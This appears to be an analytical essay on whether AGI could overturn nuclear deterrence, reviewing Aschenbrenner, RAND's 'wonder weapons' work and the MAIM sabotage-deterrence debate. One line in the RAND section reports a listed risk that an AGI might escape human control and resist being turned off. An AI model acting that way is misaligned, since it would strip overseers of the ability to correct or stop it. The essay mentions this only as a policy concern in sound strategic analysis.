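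Aschenbrenner's example for missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles, many of which were actually slow drones. The same success rate against the roughly 1,600 warheads that Russia deploys on ballistic missiles would let 16 through. To stop more of them, he relies on huge numbers of interceptors. Even 1,000 for each of Russia's 324 land-based missiles would be 324,000, which is why this part of the argument needs robot factories. Two essays from 2026 examine whether the defender could afford them.

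Aschenbrenner's argument is open to the objection that defenders adapt, because he compares a future superpower's sensors with "current nuclear submarines", meaning those of 2024. Elsewhere in the chapter he describes the losing side as "pre-superintelligence militaries", but a rival only two years behind might not fit that description for long.

### What Aschenbrenner hedged

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical friction would slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage would not require "godlike" advances and that a billion superintelligent scientists could do a great deal. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he says the error bars are extremely large. He also accepts that robotics might delay progress by a few years, because engineers have to test robots in the physical world and build the first ones before robots can run the factories.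 He expects social resistance and regulation to slow the wider economy, but thinks competition might force governments to remove such barriers to military production.

A delay of a few years in building the drones could weaken Aschenbrenner's argument more than he recognises. Suppose the United States reaches superintelligence two years before China but then needs three years to build them. By then, China will have had its own superintelligence for a year, which it could have used to design decoys, search for intruders and rebuild its command system. The United States would still be ahead, but China's forces would no longer be the ones Aschenbrenner describes.

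Aschenbrenner was more cautious in conversation, telling Patel that he had "some uncertainty on how easy that decisive advantage will be". He was fairly confident that a state with superintelligence, a two-year lead and the robots would have the advantage. He thought a state might also gain it earlier, by manipulating enemy generals or deactivating their weapons.

Aschenbrenner also expected the period before the robots arrived to be extremely dangerous. A rival about to fall permanently behind would have a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centres, which are large and cannot move. He thought the United States would have to protect them by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had done for West Berlin, though he called this a terrible option.

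His plan therefore relies on nuclear deterrence just before the time when he thinks superintelligence could defeat it. China would still have its nuclear weapons then, and could threaten to use them unless the United States stopped. The chapter doesn't discuss that threat, which would be more credible than most nuclear threats if Chinese leaders believed they were about to lose their deterrent, and with it their ability to resist any later demand.

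Aschenbrenner recommends offering China a deal, not launching a disarming strike, once it is clear that the United States will win. America would leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous weapons and AI. But the objection that nobody can test a disarming strike applies to this plan too. If American leaders couldn't be sure that the strike would work, Chinese leaders would have even less reason to make concessions because of it.

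### The reply from Goldstein and Salib

The first critics in the legal and national-security magazine *Lawfare* focused on Aschenbrenner's timeline for AGI. In August 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that AGI by 2027 was unlikely because AI models could not reason. AI progress has since made much of that argument outdated, and the article did not address his claim about nuclear deterrence.

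Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote the most direct published critique of the nuclear passage, which appeared in the same magazine in March 2025. They name Aschenbrenner as one of the few writers who explicitly address nuclear deterrence. They say he could be right about AGI, "but we remain unsure", and ask military and AI experts for a much more sophisticated analysis than their critique offers.

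Goldstein and Salib begin by arguing that nuclear weapons are simple. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, and long-range missiles can work with 1950s technology. American weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could switch them all off remotely, but a drone could still damage one. Goldstein and Salib also accept that hackers might attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

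Goldstein and Salib's stronger point is that physics limits how much usable information about a submarine, such as its engine noise, can travel through churning seawater, however good sensors become. Aschenbrenner says only that sensors will improve. Goldstein and Salib also mention secrecy, but it does little to protect missiles in silos.

They then describe what a frightened nuclear state might do. As far as the public knows, only the American president can order a launch, so an assassination could at least delay one. The government could remove that weakness by giving more people authority to launch. This directly addresses Aschenbrenner's scenario of drones that kill leaders, but it would also allow more people to start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission.

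A state could also build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. An attacker that jammed the network or killed everyone who knew the code would then trigger the launch it was trying to prevent. The system wouldn't help if drones had already disabled the missiles, and a broken transmitter might start a war.

The most extreme suggestion is to hide a large nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there. If the explosions could cause a nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the climate, the weapons would not have to reach an enemy, and missile defence would be useless. But most models attribute nuclear winter mainly to soot from burning cities, so explosions in an empty region might cool the climate much less. A nuclear winter would also harm the state making the threat. Goldstein and Salib regard all these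 measures as extraordinarily dangerous, and think a state might adopt them only if it considered the threat of domination dire enough.

Goldstein and Salib's last argument limits what Aschenbrenner's opponents can claim, because it holds that the winner of an AGI race could gain a great deal of power without disarming anyone. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's survival and a nuclear threat would not have been credible. A state with AGI could likewise win proxy wars while leaving its nuclear rivals' own territory alone. Goldstein and Salib think that if China won the race, the United States could still deter an invasion but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

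They conclude that the race is dangerous even if Aschenbrenner is right about its military effects. If AGI can't defeat nuclear deterrence, winning the race won't let a state rule the world. If it can, nuclear states will take desperate measures before they lose their protection, whoever is ahead. Aschenbrenner shares much of this worry about desperate measures, which is why he wants a large lead and an early deal. They disagree with him mainly about how likely it is that AGI could defeat deterrence.

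### Aschenbrenner's later statements

News and web searches up to early December 2026 found no revision of the nuclear passage and no reply by Aschenbrenner to Goldstein and Salib, to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, or to Fearon, who cites him. The searches did not cover his X posts, recorded talks or the full text of his investor letters, so he may have replied there.

Aschenbrenner, who now runs a hedge fund, has become more specific about when he expects superintelligence. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that he gave investors the 2028 date in a letter of 24 November 2026. In an article for Tencent News, 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, describes his forecast as having two stages. In the first, already under way, AI speeds up research on algorithms. In the second, from 2028, it helps design chips and build factories and data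 centres, with robots gradually taking over construction and maintenance. This forecast is relevant to the objection that organisations must build what an AI invents, but robots that can build a data centre would not necessarily help anyone find a submarine.

The labels below therefore describe what Aschenbrenner anticipated in June 2024, before any of these critics had published. They are based on the two chapters, and on the interview where it adds something.

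| Objection | Label | What Aschenbrenner wrote or said in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and hit every weapon at once | Answered | Better sensors would find submarines and launchers, and hidden drones would disable them. He doesn't discuss the physics of seawater. |
| 2. A few survivors are enough | Set aside | He predicts no significant casualties for the attacker, without explaining why no weapons would survive. |
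| 3. Nobody can test the attack | Not addressed | He never asks why a leader would trust the plan. |
| 4. Command systems are redundant, isolated or automatic | Not addressed | He proposes hacking and killing leaders, but doesn't mention backup networks or automatic retaliation. |
| 5. Weapons can arrive by other means | Set aside | He imagines undetectable ways to deliver nuclear weapons, but only as a general danger, not as a way for a rival to retaliate. |
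| 6. The defender adapts | Answered in part | Research would move too fast for the rival to keep up. He doesn't discuss cheap measures such as decoys. |
| 7. Organisations must build the weapons | Conceded in part, and answered | He accepts friction and a few years' delay, but expects robot factories and military competition to overcome them. |

Two remarks in the interview with Patel complicate these labels. Aschenbrenner cited Stuxnet as proof that a state can get into an isolated nuclear programme, which bears on objection 4, though he was discussing espionage against AI labs. In explaining why Cold War arms control had been stable, he also said that when the superpowers had thousands of warheads, it hardly mattered if a rogue state built its first. That seems to contradict objection 2, but he was comparing the sizes of arsenals rather than the damage a few warheads could do.

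## RAND and "wonder weapons": from capability to perception

Eight months after Aschenbrenner's essay, RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a more cautious list of the problems AGI might create for national security, with sudden, decisive "wonder weapons" first. In September 2025 they helped edit the volume that contains Fearon's chapter. They did not dispute Fearon's technical case, but stressed that states might go to war over a capability that nobody had.

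### The five hard problems

Mitre (2025) presented the list to a Senate subcommittee on 25 March in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He and Predd had published a paper with the same title a month earlier. Fearon later went through the list in his chapter.

| Problem | What Mitre told the Senate | Fearon's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wonder weapons | The first state to get AGI might suddenly gain a decisive weapon | Not likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks |
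| 2. Systemic shifts | AGI might change the balance of power in favour of states that adopt it well | Same as for wonder weapons |
| 3. Empowered non-experts | AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to build dangerous weapons | Deserves more attention |
| 4. Artificial entities | An AGI might escape human control and resist being turned off | No considered view |
| 5. Instability | States racing for AGI might misjudge one another and start a conflict | Deserves more attention, to some extent |

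Mitre gave no probability for wonder weapons, saying only that AGI "might" produce one. He said that experts disputed the pace of AI progress, but that AGI was plausible enough and its consequences profound enough to plan for. Under problem 2, he also gave a reason to doubt problem 1, saying that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. This is close to the objection that organisations must still build and field what an AI invents. He cited a 2010 book by Michael Horowitz, who later edited the 2025 volume with him.

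Mitre's example of a wonder weapon was an AI so good at finding weaknesses in enemy computer systems that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike". The victim could not hit back in cyberspace but would still have its missiles. In discussing problem 2, he came closer to the survival of nuclear forces when he suggested that AGI could upset the balance between hiders and finders. Other writers use the term more broadly. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay sceptical of such weapons, gives as one typical example an AGI that reveals the location of a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. Fearon's chapter therefore rebuts a stronger claim than the one Mitre made to the Senate.

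### How the editors introduced Fearon's chapter

In their introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mitre, Predd, Horowitz and two other editors call Fearon's analysis "a powerful work of strategic sobriety". They fairly summarise his main objections and his conclusion that a nuclear-armed state would still be too dangerous to invade.

But the editors don't endorse these claims. They attribute each one to Fearon, and they soften his conclusion. He writes that AGI will not repeal the nuclear revolution, but they summarize him as thinking that AGI's worst effects are "potentially overstated". When they return to him at the end, they grant his point only for the sake of argument ("Even if Fearon is right") and ask how the perception of AGI's power would affect what states do. They don't mention that the two dangers he considers unlikely came from Mitre and Predd's own list. None of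 this is good evidence that they privately disagreed with him, since editors of a collection whose contributors disagree have good reason not to take sides.

The editors add that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if a disarming strike were "a technical fantasy". They present this as a lesson from Karl Mueller's chapter, but the phrase is their own. Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, never says whether a disarming strike is possible.

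### How a belief could start a war

Mueller argues that an AI race could cause a war that would not otherwise happen only if it gave leaders a motive to use force, such as insecurity or a feeling of invincibility. Deterrence would also have to fail, meaning that leaders decided force was worth the risk. Both depend on what leaders believe. Mueller thinks their expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is or what it could do.

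He concentrates on the danger of preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop or slow a rival's AI project before the rival becomes much stronger. He lists four advantages that AGI's advocates have said it could give a state: military and cyber forces that nobody can resist, defences against even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Leaders who expected a rival to build such defences would expect to lose their own nuclear deterrent.

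The frightened state could attack data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models or the people who build them, using missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. It would not need a splendid first strike of its own, and even delaying its rival's AI work might seem worthwhile.

Mueller doesn't treat such attacks as inevitable. China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Wars between states are rare, and Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe AI has made the world much more dangerous.

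### Three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project

Mueller divides the possible protections into denial, punishment and reassurance. A simple inequality, which is not his, shows what each would change. Suppose a state's leaders think there is a probability *p* that a rival will gain and use a disarming capability, which would cost them *L*. Attacking the rival's AI project would cut that probability by a share *r*, at a cost *C* that includes the risk of retaliation. If they considered nothing else, they would attack when

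*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100, *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is 50 per cent, the attack is worth 5 to them, so they would go ahead if it cost 4.

Denial, which Mueller calls "protect and preempt", lowers *r*. A state can harden its data centres, hide them, defend them against missiles or spread the work over more sites. If this reduced *r* to 30 per cent, the attack would be worth only 3. But the state pays for these defences in advance, some of them slow its own AI research, and the attacker can look for unprotected targets. Mueller adds that denial works badly when attacks cost little. A cyberattack that cost only 0.1 would be worth trying even if *r* were 2 per cent. A state could instead destroy its rival's means of attack first, but that might start a major war.

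Punishment, or "threaten and respond", raises *C*. It may be cheaper than protecting everything, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. Mueller doubts that damaging the attacker's own AI industry would be enough, since a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its industry to cripple the leader's. Nuclear weapons help deter a large attack, but a threat to use them over minor sabotage is hardly credible. A precise red line makes a threat more believable but also shows the rival how far it can safely go. Threats do little to deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous.

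Reassurance, or "reassure and reward", lowers *p* or makes losing the race less frightening. Mueller cites Japan as a warning, because it started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. The United States and China could develop some AI together or be more open about their projects. A state could even leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable on purpose, an idea Mueller takes from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had already assessed that paper's sabotage proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mueller thinks deliberate vulnerability would be hard to arrange, because the American industry is large, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies. Promises can also fail, so he favours benefits that continue only while both sides behave well.

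These approaches can undermine one another. A state can't make its data centres both as safe as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, and technology it shares to calm a rival may also strengthen the rival's forces. Mueller therefore particularly favours measures with few such conflicts, including backup capacity and better ways to trace covert attacks.

### Brundage on the incentive to strike first

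Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, connects this fear to nuclear weapons in his chapter of the same volume. He warns that a state might believe a rival was close to building AI that could "instantly neutralize its nuclear deterrent". The state could then feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information. Cold War leaders had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and build confidence between their armed forces, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. States might also assume the worst about a rival's civilian AI because the same systems have military uses.

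Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. A shorter timeline makes Brundage's scenario more plausible, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent within months can't wait years for new submarines.

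Brundage proposes shared safety and security standards. States would verify compliance partly by tracking advanced computer chips, and would enforce the standards with rewards, trade penalties and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. He acknowledges that this last measure may look much like the pre-emptive strike he fears, but says it differs because it would punish violations of rules defined in advance. A government that had never accepted the rules might not find this distinction reassuring.

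Other contributors to the volume disagree about whether uncertainty makes states more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how advanced their rivals are, so faster and more transparent progress could be safer. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that states are less willing to take drastic action when they are uncertain about the size and durability of a lead. Both views could be right about different states. A leading state that is unsure of its advantage has reason not to gamble on it, while a state that has fallen behind may be frightened because it can't tell how far behind it is.

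### Whether the argument answers the objections

Fearon asks whether a disarming strike would work, while Mueller and Brundage ask what states would do if they believed AI was about to give a rival decisive power. Their argument about perception doesn't explain how an attacker would find every submarine or stop a smuggled bomb. The editors list several of Fearon's objections, argue against none of them, and turn to what leaders might believe. Mueller and Brundage don't address most of the objections, but they were writing their own chapters, not replies to his.

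In March 2025, six months before Fearon's chapter appeared, Mitre told the Senate that perceptions of AGI "could become as critical as the technology itself", so the editors did not invent this argument to escape Fearon's criticism. Mitre said this under problem 5, and the risk he described could arise even if the wonder weapon in problem 1 did not exist.

One of Fearon's objections strengthens the perception argument. If nobody can test a disarming strike, the potential victim can't be sure it would fail, even though the attacker can't be sure it would work. In the calculation above, leaders had a reason to attack although they put the danger at only 10 per cent. Mueller could therefore be right that AGI could cause a war, even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do.

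The objection that defenders adapt is harder to reconcile with the perception argument. A frightened state could build decoys and better launchers instead of bombing data centres, which would lower *p* without the same risk of war. Fearon recommends making second-strike forces more robust for much the same reason. This works only if those forces would survive, or at least if leaders think they would, so the debate still has to address capability as well as perception. An accurate briefing about submarines and decoys would help prevent a war if Fearon is right, but would leave the state exposed if he is wrong.

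### Whether strategists help create the belief

Mueller advises a country leading the AGI race not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential when its rival is insecure. His advice is mainly for the United States, but he thinks the US government has less influence over beliefs about that potential than companies and individuals who gain from exaggeration because it attracts investment.

This advice conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal. He wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage", and Chinese leaders would have to believe this to accept the deal. Mueller worries that the same belief could persuade them to attack before it was too late.

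Cautious claims can become less cautious as people repeat them. The day after Mitre testified, The Washington Times (2025) opened its story by reporting that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for the sudden emergence of "wonder weapons" in cyberspace, and quoted his "might" only later. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports Mueller's general point about companies' incentives, though its evidence does not concern nuclear weapons. It describes how American technology firms used competition with China to resist regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

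RAND's exercises give some evidence that these beliefs affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants used their own definitions of AGI, so the exercises can't show that the belief caused this preference. People who already favoured forceful policies may have been more inclined to see AGI as a decisive weapon. The exercises also provide little evidence about what leaders in Beijing believe.

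### RAND's wording after the first list

In July 2025, two months before Fearon's chapter appeared, Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, published "The Real AI Race" in *Foreign Affairs*. Their summary of the article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describes five races with China. Besides racing to invent AGI, the United States must bring AI into its national security agencies and its economy, supply AI infrastructure to other countries, and avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety. They say a first-mover advantage "may not prove decisive" as advanced models become more accessible. This puts more weight on adoption than the wonder-weapon problem did. But they still describe the aim of military integration as a "decisive" advantage, and they don't discuss whether that advantage would extend to a rival's nuclear forces.

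Predd made a more precautionary argument with Matan Chorev that month in RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, which starts from the fact that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop or change national security. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* likewise treats AGI as a "technically credible possibility", because a government that assumed otherwise could be left without ideas if AGI arrived. This is a good reason to plan, but it doesn't help a government choose which threats to spend money on. Fearon's warning about Calvinball applies, since a government that prepared for every power physics allows would never finish. Before entering a costly race to build wonder weapons first, a government would need some estimate of how likely they are.

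By 2026 Mueller was starting from the premise that the danger came from expectations. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns about an all-out race driven by "expectations" that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This approach is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also puts resilience at the centre of a competitive AI strategy.

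RAND authors still use the original term, however. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes destabilising "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes in a series of game-theory models of the race. When Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI, the rivals may gain a reason to cooperate on limiting the technology's spread.

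## "Superintelligence Strategy" and its authors' reply to critics

A month after Mitre and Predd published their list, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would fear a rival's superintelligence enough to sabotage the rival's AI projects. They hoped to turn that fear into a stable form of deterrence. None of the three specialises in nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

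"Superintelligence Strategy" also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making AI chips domestically. Its nuclear argument is in the part on deterrence.

### Two levels of advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage that a "superweapon" might bring. The first, subnuclear dominance, would let a state subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still worked. The paper's examples of weapons for this level are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. The second, a strategic monopoly, would overturn the nuclear balance itself and leave the state's rivals at its mercy.

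Their argument is harder to refute than Aschenbrenner's because it separates the two levels. A state could gain subnuclear dominance without finding any of its rival's submarines, so most of the seven objections don't apply to that claim. But a country whose power grid had collapsed would still have its missiles, and could threaten to fire them unless the attack ended. The dominant state would therefore have to avoid doing anything its victim considered worth a nuclear war.

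For the second level, Hendrycks and colleagues list four possibilities, plus weapons that nobody can yet foresee. A "transparent ocean" would reveal submarines. AI might locate every mobile launcher. A "fog of war machine" could deceive a rival about what the attacker was doing. A missile defence might leave the rival unable to strike back. They cover all of this in one paragraph and do not explain how the sensors or interceptors would work.

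The fog-of-war machine is an odd item on this list, because Geist's machines would help a state hide its forces. Fearon's complaint about Calvinball applies to the weapons nobody can foresee. Lonergan cites the three authors as an example of hype about AI and deterrence.

Hendrycks was more cautious in a post announcing the paper. He wrote that a strategic monopoly probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction, which he called "a high bar", but he thought a state with superintelligence might do this in several ways. He added that the prospect of superweapons helps explain why powerful states will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, an explanation that requires only that leaders fear such weapons.

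### How MAIM is meant to work

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues think the state would feel threatened whether or not the rival could control its AI, because an uncontrolled AI might endanger everyone and a controlled one might give the rival a strategic monopoly. A rival that expected sabotage would have much less reason to start.

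The sabotage could begin with covert tampering with training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to attack.

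At first, Hendrycks and his co-authors relied heavily on the nuclear comparison. The abstract of "Superintelligence Strategy" describes MAIM as "resembling" mutual assured destruction (MAD). In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly had eventually given way to the stability of MAD, and that AI might soon enter a "parallel deterrence dynamic".

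The authors softened one sentence of the paper's executive summary after its launch. In the summary that Hendrycks posted at the launch in March, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the version dated 14 April, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The change shifts the emphasis from attacks to threats. The sentence that compares MAIM with MAD and predicts that no power would dare to seek a strategic monopoly did not change.

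### The four critiques

The first critics were defence specialists. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, political scientists at RAND, responded within weeks. They doubted that threats of sabotage would be credible, that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify an attack, or that a threatened state would give up its project.

The other critics came mostly from AI policy. In April 2025, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy listed seven conditions that had made nuclear deterrence effective. They concluded that MAIM clearly lacked four and might lack the other three. Later that month, in *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested MAIM against a checklist drawn from deterrence theory. He found MAIM's red lines, the thresholds that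 would trigger an attack, especially weak.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written about government secrecy, followed in August 2025 with a critique in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks, the lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, edits that magazine, and his organisation funds it.

Most of this criticism concerned sabotage, and some critics accepted the nuclear premise. Arnold agreed that the first state with superintelligence would probably dominate the world. Abecassis cited a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal as an example of a decisive advantage, without asking whether anyone could build one. Wildeford and Delaney questioned the premise. They thought nuclear states could probably harden their systems enough to survive an AI-enabled first strike or cyberattack, and so keep a credible second strike.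 Neither is a nuclear specialist, but Fearon and Winter-Levy later made the same objection in detail.

### The reply on coercion and escalation

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to all four critiques by name in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published on 22 September 2025. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety with a background in mathematics and computer science.

Rehman and colleagues had called threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that the state threatening sabotage is defending itself. Even if that justifies the threat, it would still be coercive, and the threatened state would probably dispute that it was the aggressor. The justification also depends partly on their claim that a bid for complete power could get around MAD. If the submarines of the state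 threatening sabotage would survive, that state would be risking a war to prevent a smaller harm.

Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that governments regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change, since MAD itself would have sounded absurd in 1930. There is some evidence for this. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that in September 2026 a former official called for the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development and to consider options including strikes on data centres. But one former official's report doesn't show that any government has accepted the idea, or that norms will change before superintelligence arrives.

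The critics also doubted that governments would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and that cyber commands prepare attacks on it. This is a good answer about preparation, but a national leader would still have to believe the warnings and order the attack.

Rehman and colleagues feared that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They even say that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. They think MAIM would reduce the danger by giving states agreed steps and regular communication. That is a reasonable case for talking to rivals, but a state could talk to them without adopting a policy of sabotage.

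Hendrycks and Khoja have a weaker answer to the possibility that nuclear weapons would deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney cited the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might therefore risk American dominance rather than attack American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as proof that a vague threat can work, and observe that no rival seems keen to find out what would trigger retaliation. But if that threat protects the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres, and MAIM depends on rivals being willing to attack them.

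### The reply on visibility and red lines

Arnold argued that the United States and China would struggle to tell how close the other was to superintelligence. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but better algorithms might matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less than leading American ones. Progress might also come too quickly to detect, or be spread across too many laboratories to watch. Spies sent to monitor a rival could also steal its methods, so each side would try harder to keep them out.

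A state might lose its only chance to respond if it missed a breakthrough, or start a needless war if it mistook an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but again say that this is true of any race. They add that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. But detecting that heat by satellite doesn't reveal what the computers are calculating, and neither does verifying where chips are, one of the measures they propose. Inspections of data centres could reveal more, though the rival would have to allow them.

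Abecassis found this reasoning circular, because a state needs transparency to know when to threaten sabotage, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to gain transparency by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states start deterrence with the spying and cyber capabilities they already have and add inspections later. This could work if the early spying is good enough, but Arnold doubts that it would be.

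The main red line in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Abecassis thought this left too little time to respond, because a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Wildeford and Delaney added that a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

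Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They argue that deterrence doesn't require exact thresholds, much as laws that rely on words like "reasonable" still influence behaviour. If a rival misunderstood, they say, a small act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

Hendrycks and Khoja are convincing that threats need not be exact to deter, since states have often deterred one another with vague ones. They are less convincing about time, because if projections range from days to years, a state that plans for years could find that it has already lost. They say inspections would let states set earlier red lines, which brings them closer to Abecassis, who recommended acting when advanced chips are made or gathered in data centres. In a later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature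 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues called for states to agree to halt dangerous AI advances.

### Attribution, retaliation and whether sabotage deters

Wildeford and Delaney objected that a victim might not know who had attacked it and might be unable to retaliate. Both would be serious failures in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on attacking a project before it succeeds, so it does not require a surviving second-strike capability or a known attacker. A company that expects its training run to be sabotaged has less reason to begin, even if it doesn't know who would do it.

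This answers the objection about retaliation. It only partly answers the one about attribution, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to send a message. If engineers think a failed training run was an ordinary fault, the sabotage sends no message. If they blame the wrong country, the response may fall on that country.

They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States, China and Russia all have them.

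Rehman and colleagues raised a more basic problem, which is that the threat gives a state little reason to stop. At worst, a state that ignores the threat loses its AI programme, which it would also lose by giving in. To take invented numbers, suppose a project costs 10 and superintelligence is worth 100. If sabotage succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the project's expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage alone would deter it only if it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

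Abecassis gives reasons to doubt such a high rate. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he took part in, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. An attacker trying to end a rival's AI programme, like one trying to destroy its nuclear forces, has many targets and cannot rehearse the whole attack. But data centres are much easier to find than submarines, and an attacker that only wants to delay the programme does not need to hit them all.

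A state could make up for unreliable sabotage with punishment. In the example, wider attacks that reduce the target's payoff by another 15 would deter it even at an 80 per cent success rate, because the project would then be worth −5. But as Abecassis warns, this would turn a threat to break computers into a threat of general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would continue under those conditions. The first two points lower the standard for success from preventing superintelligence to delaying it. That makes MAIM easier to defend, but delay alone would not remove the danger that justified MAIM, which is that one state could gain a strategic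 monopoly.

### The parallel with MAD becomes "pedagogical"

Hendrycks and Khoja now call the parallel between MAIM and MAD "pedagogical", meaning that it helps explain MAIM but doesn't support the argument for it. They base that argument on features of AI, such as the vulnerability of data centres. They say MAD works by retaliation and has lasted for decades, whereas MAIM works by pre-emption and has to last only until states can agree on something easier to verify. They think it's unhelpful to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, which itself survived strains on its assumptions.

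This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects MAIM merely because it differs from MAD. But it also gives up the record of nuclear deterrence, which was the best-known evidence that mutual threats can keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* had invited the comparison through the name MAIM and in its abstract. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists MAIM among the proposals that adapt specific nuclear concepts to AI.

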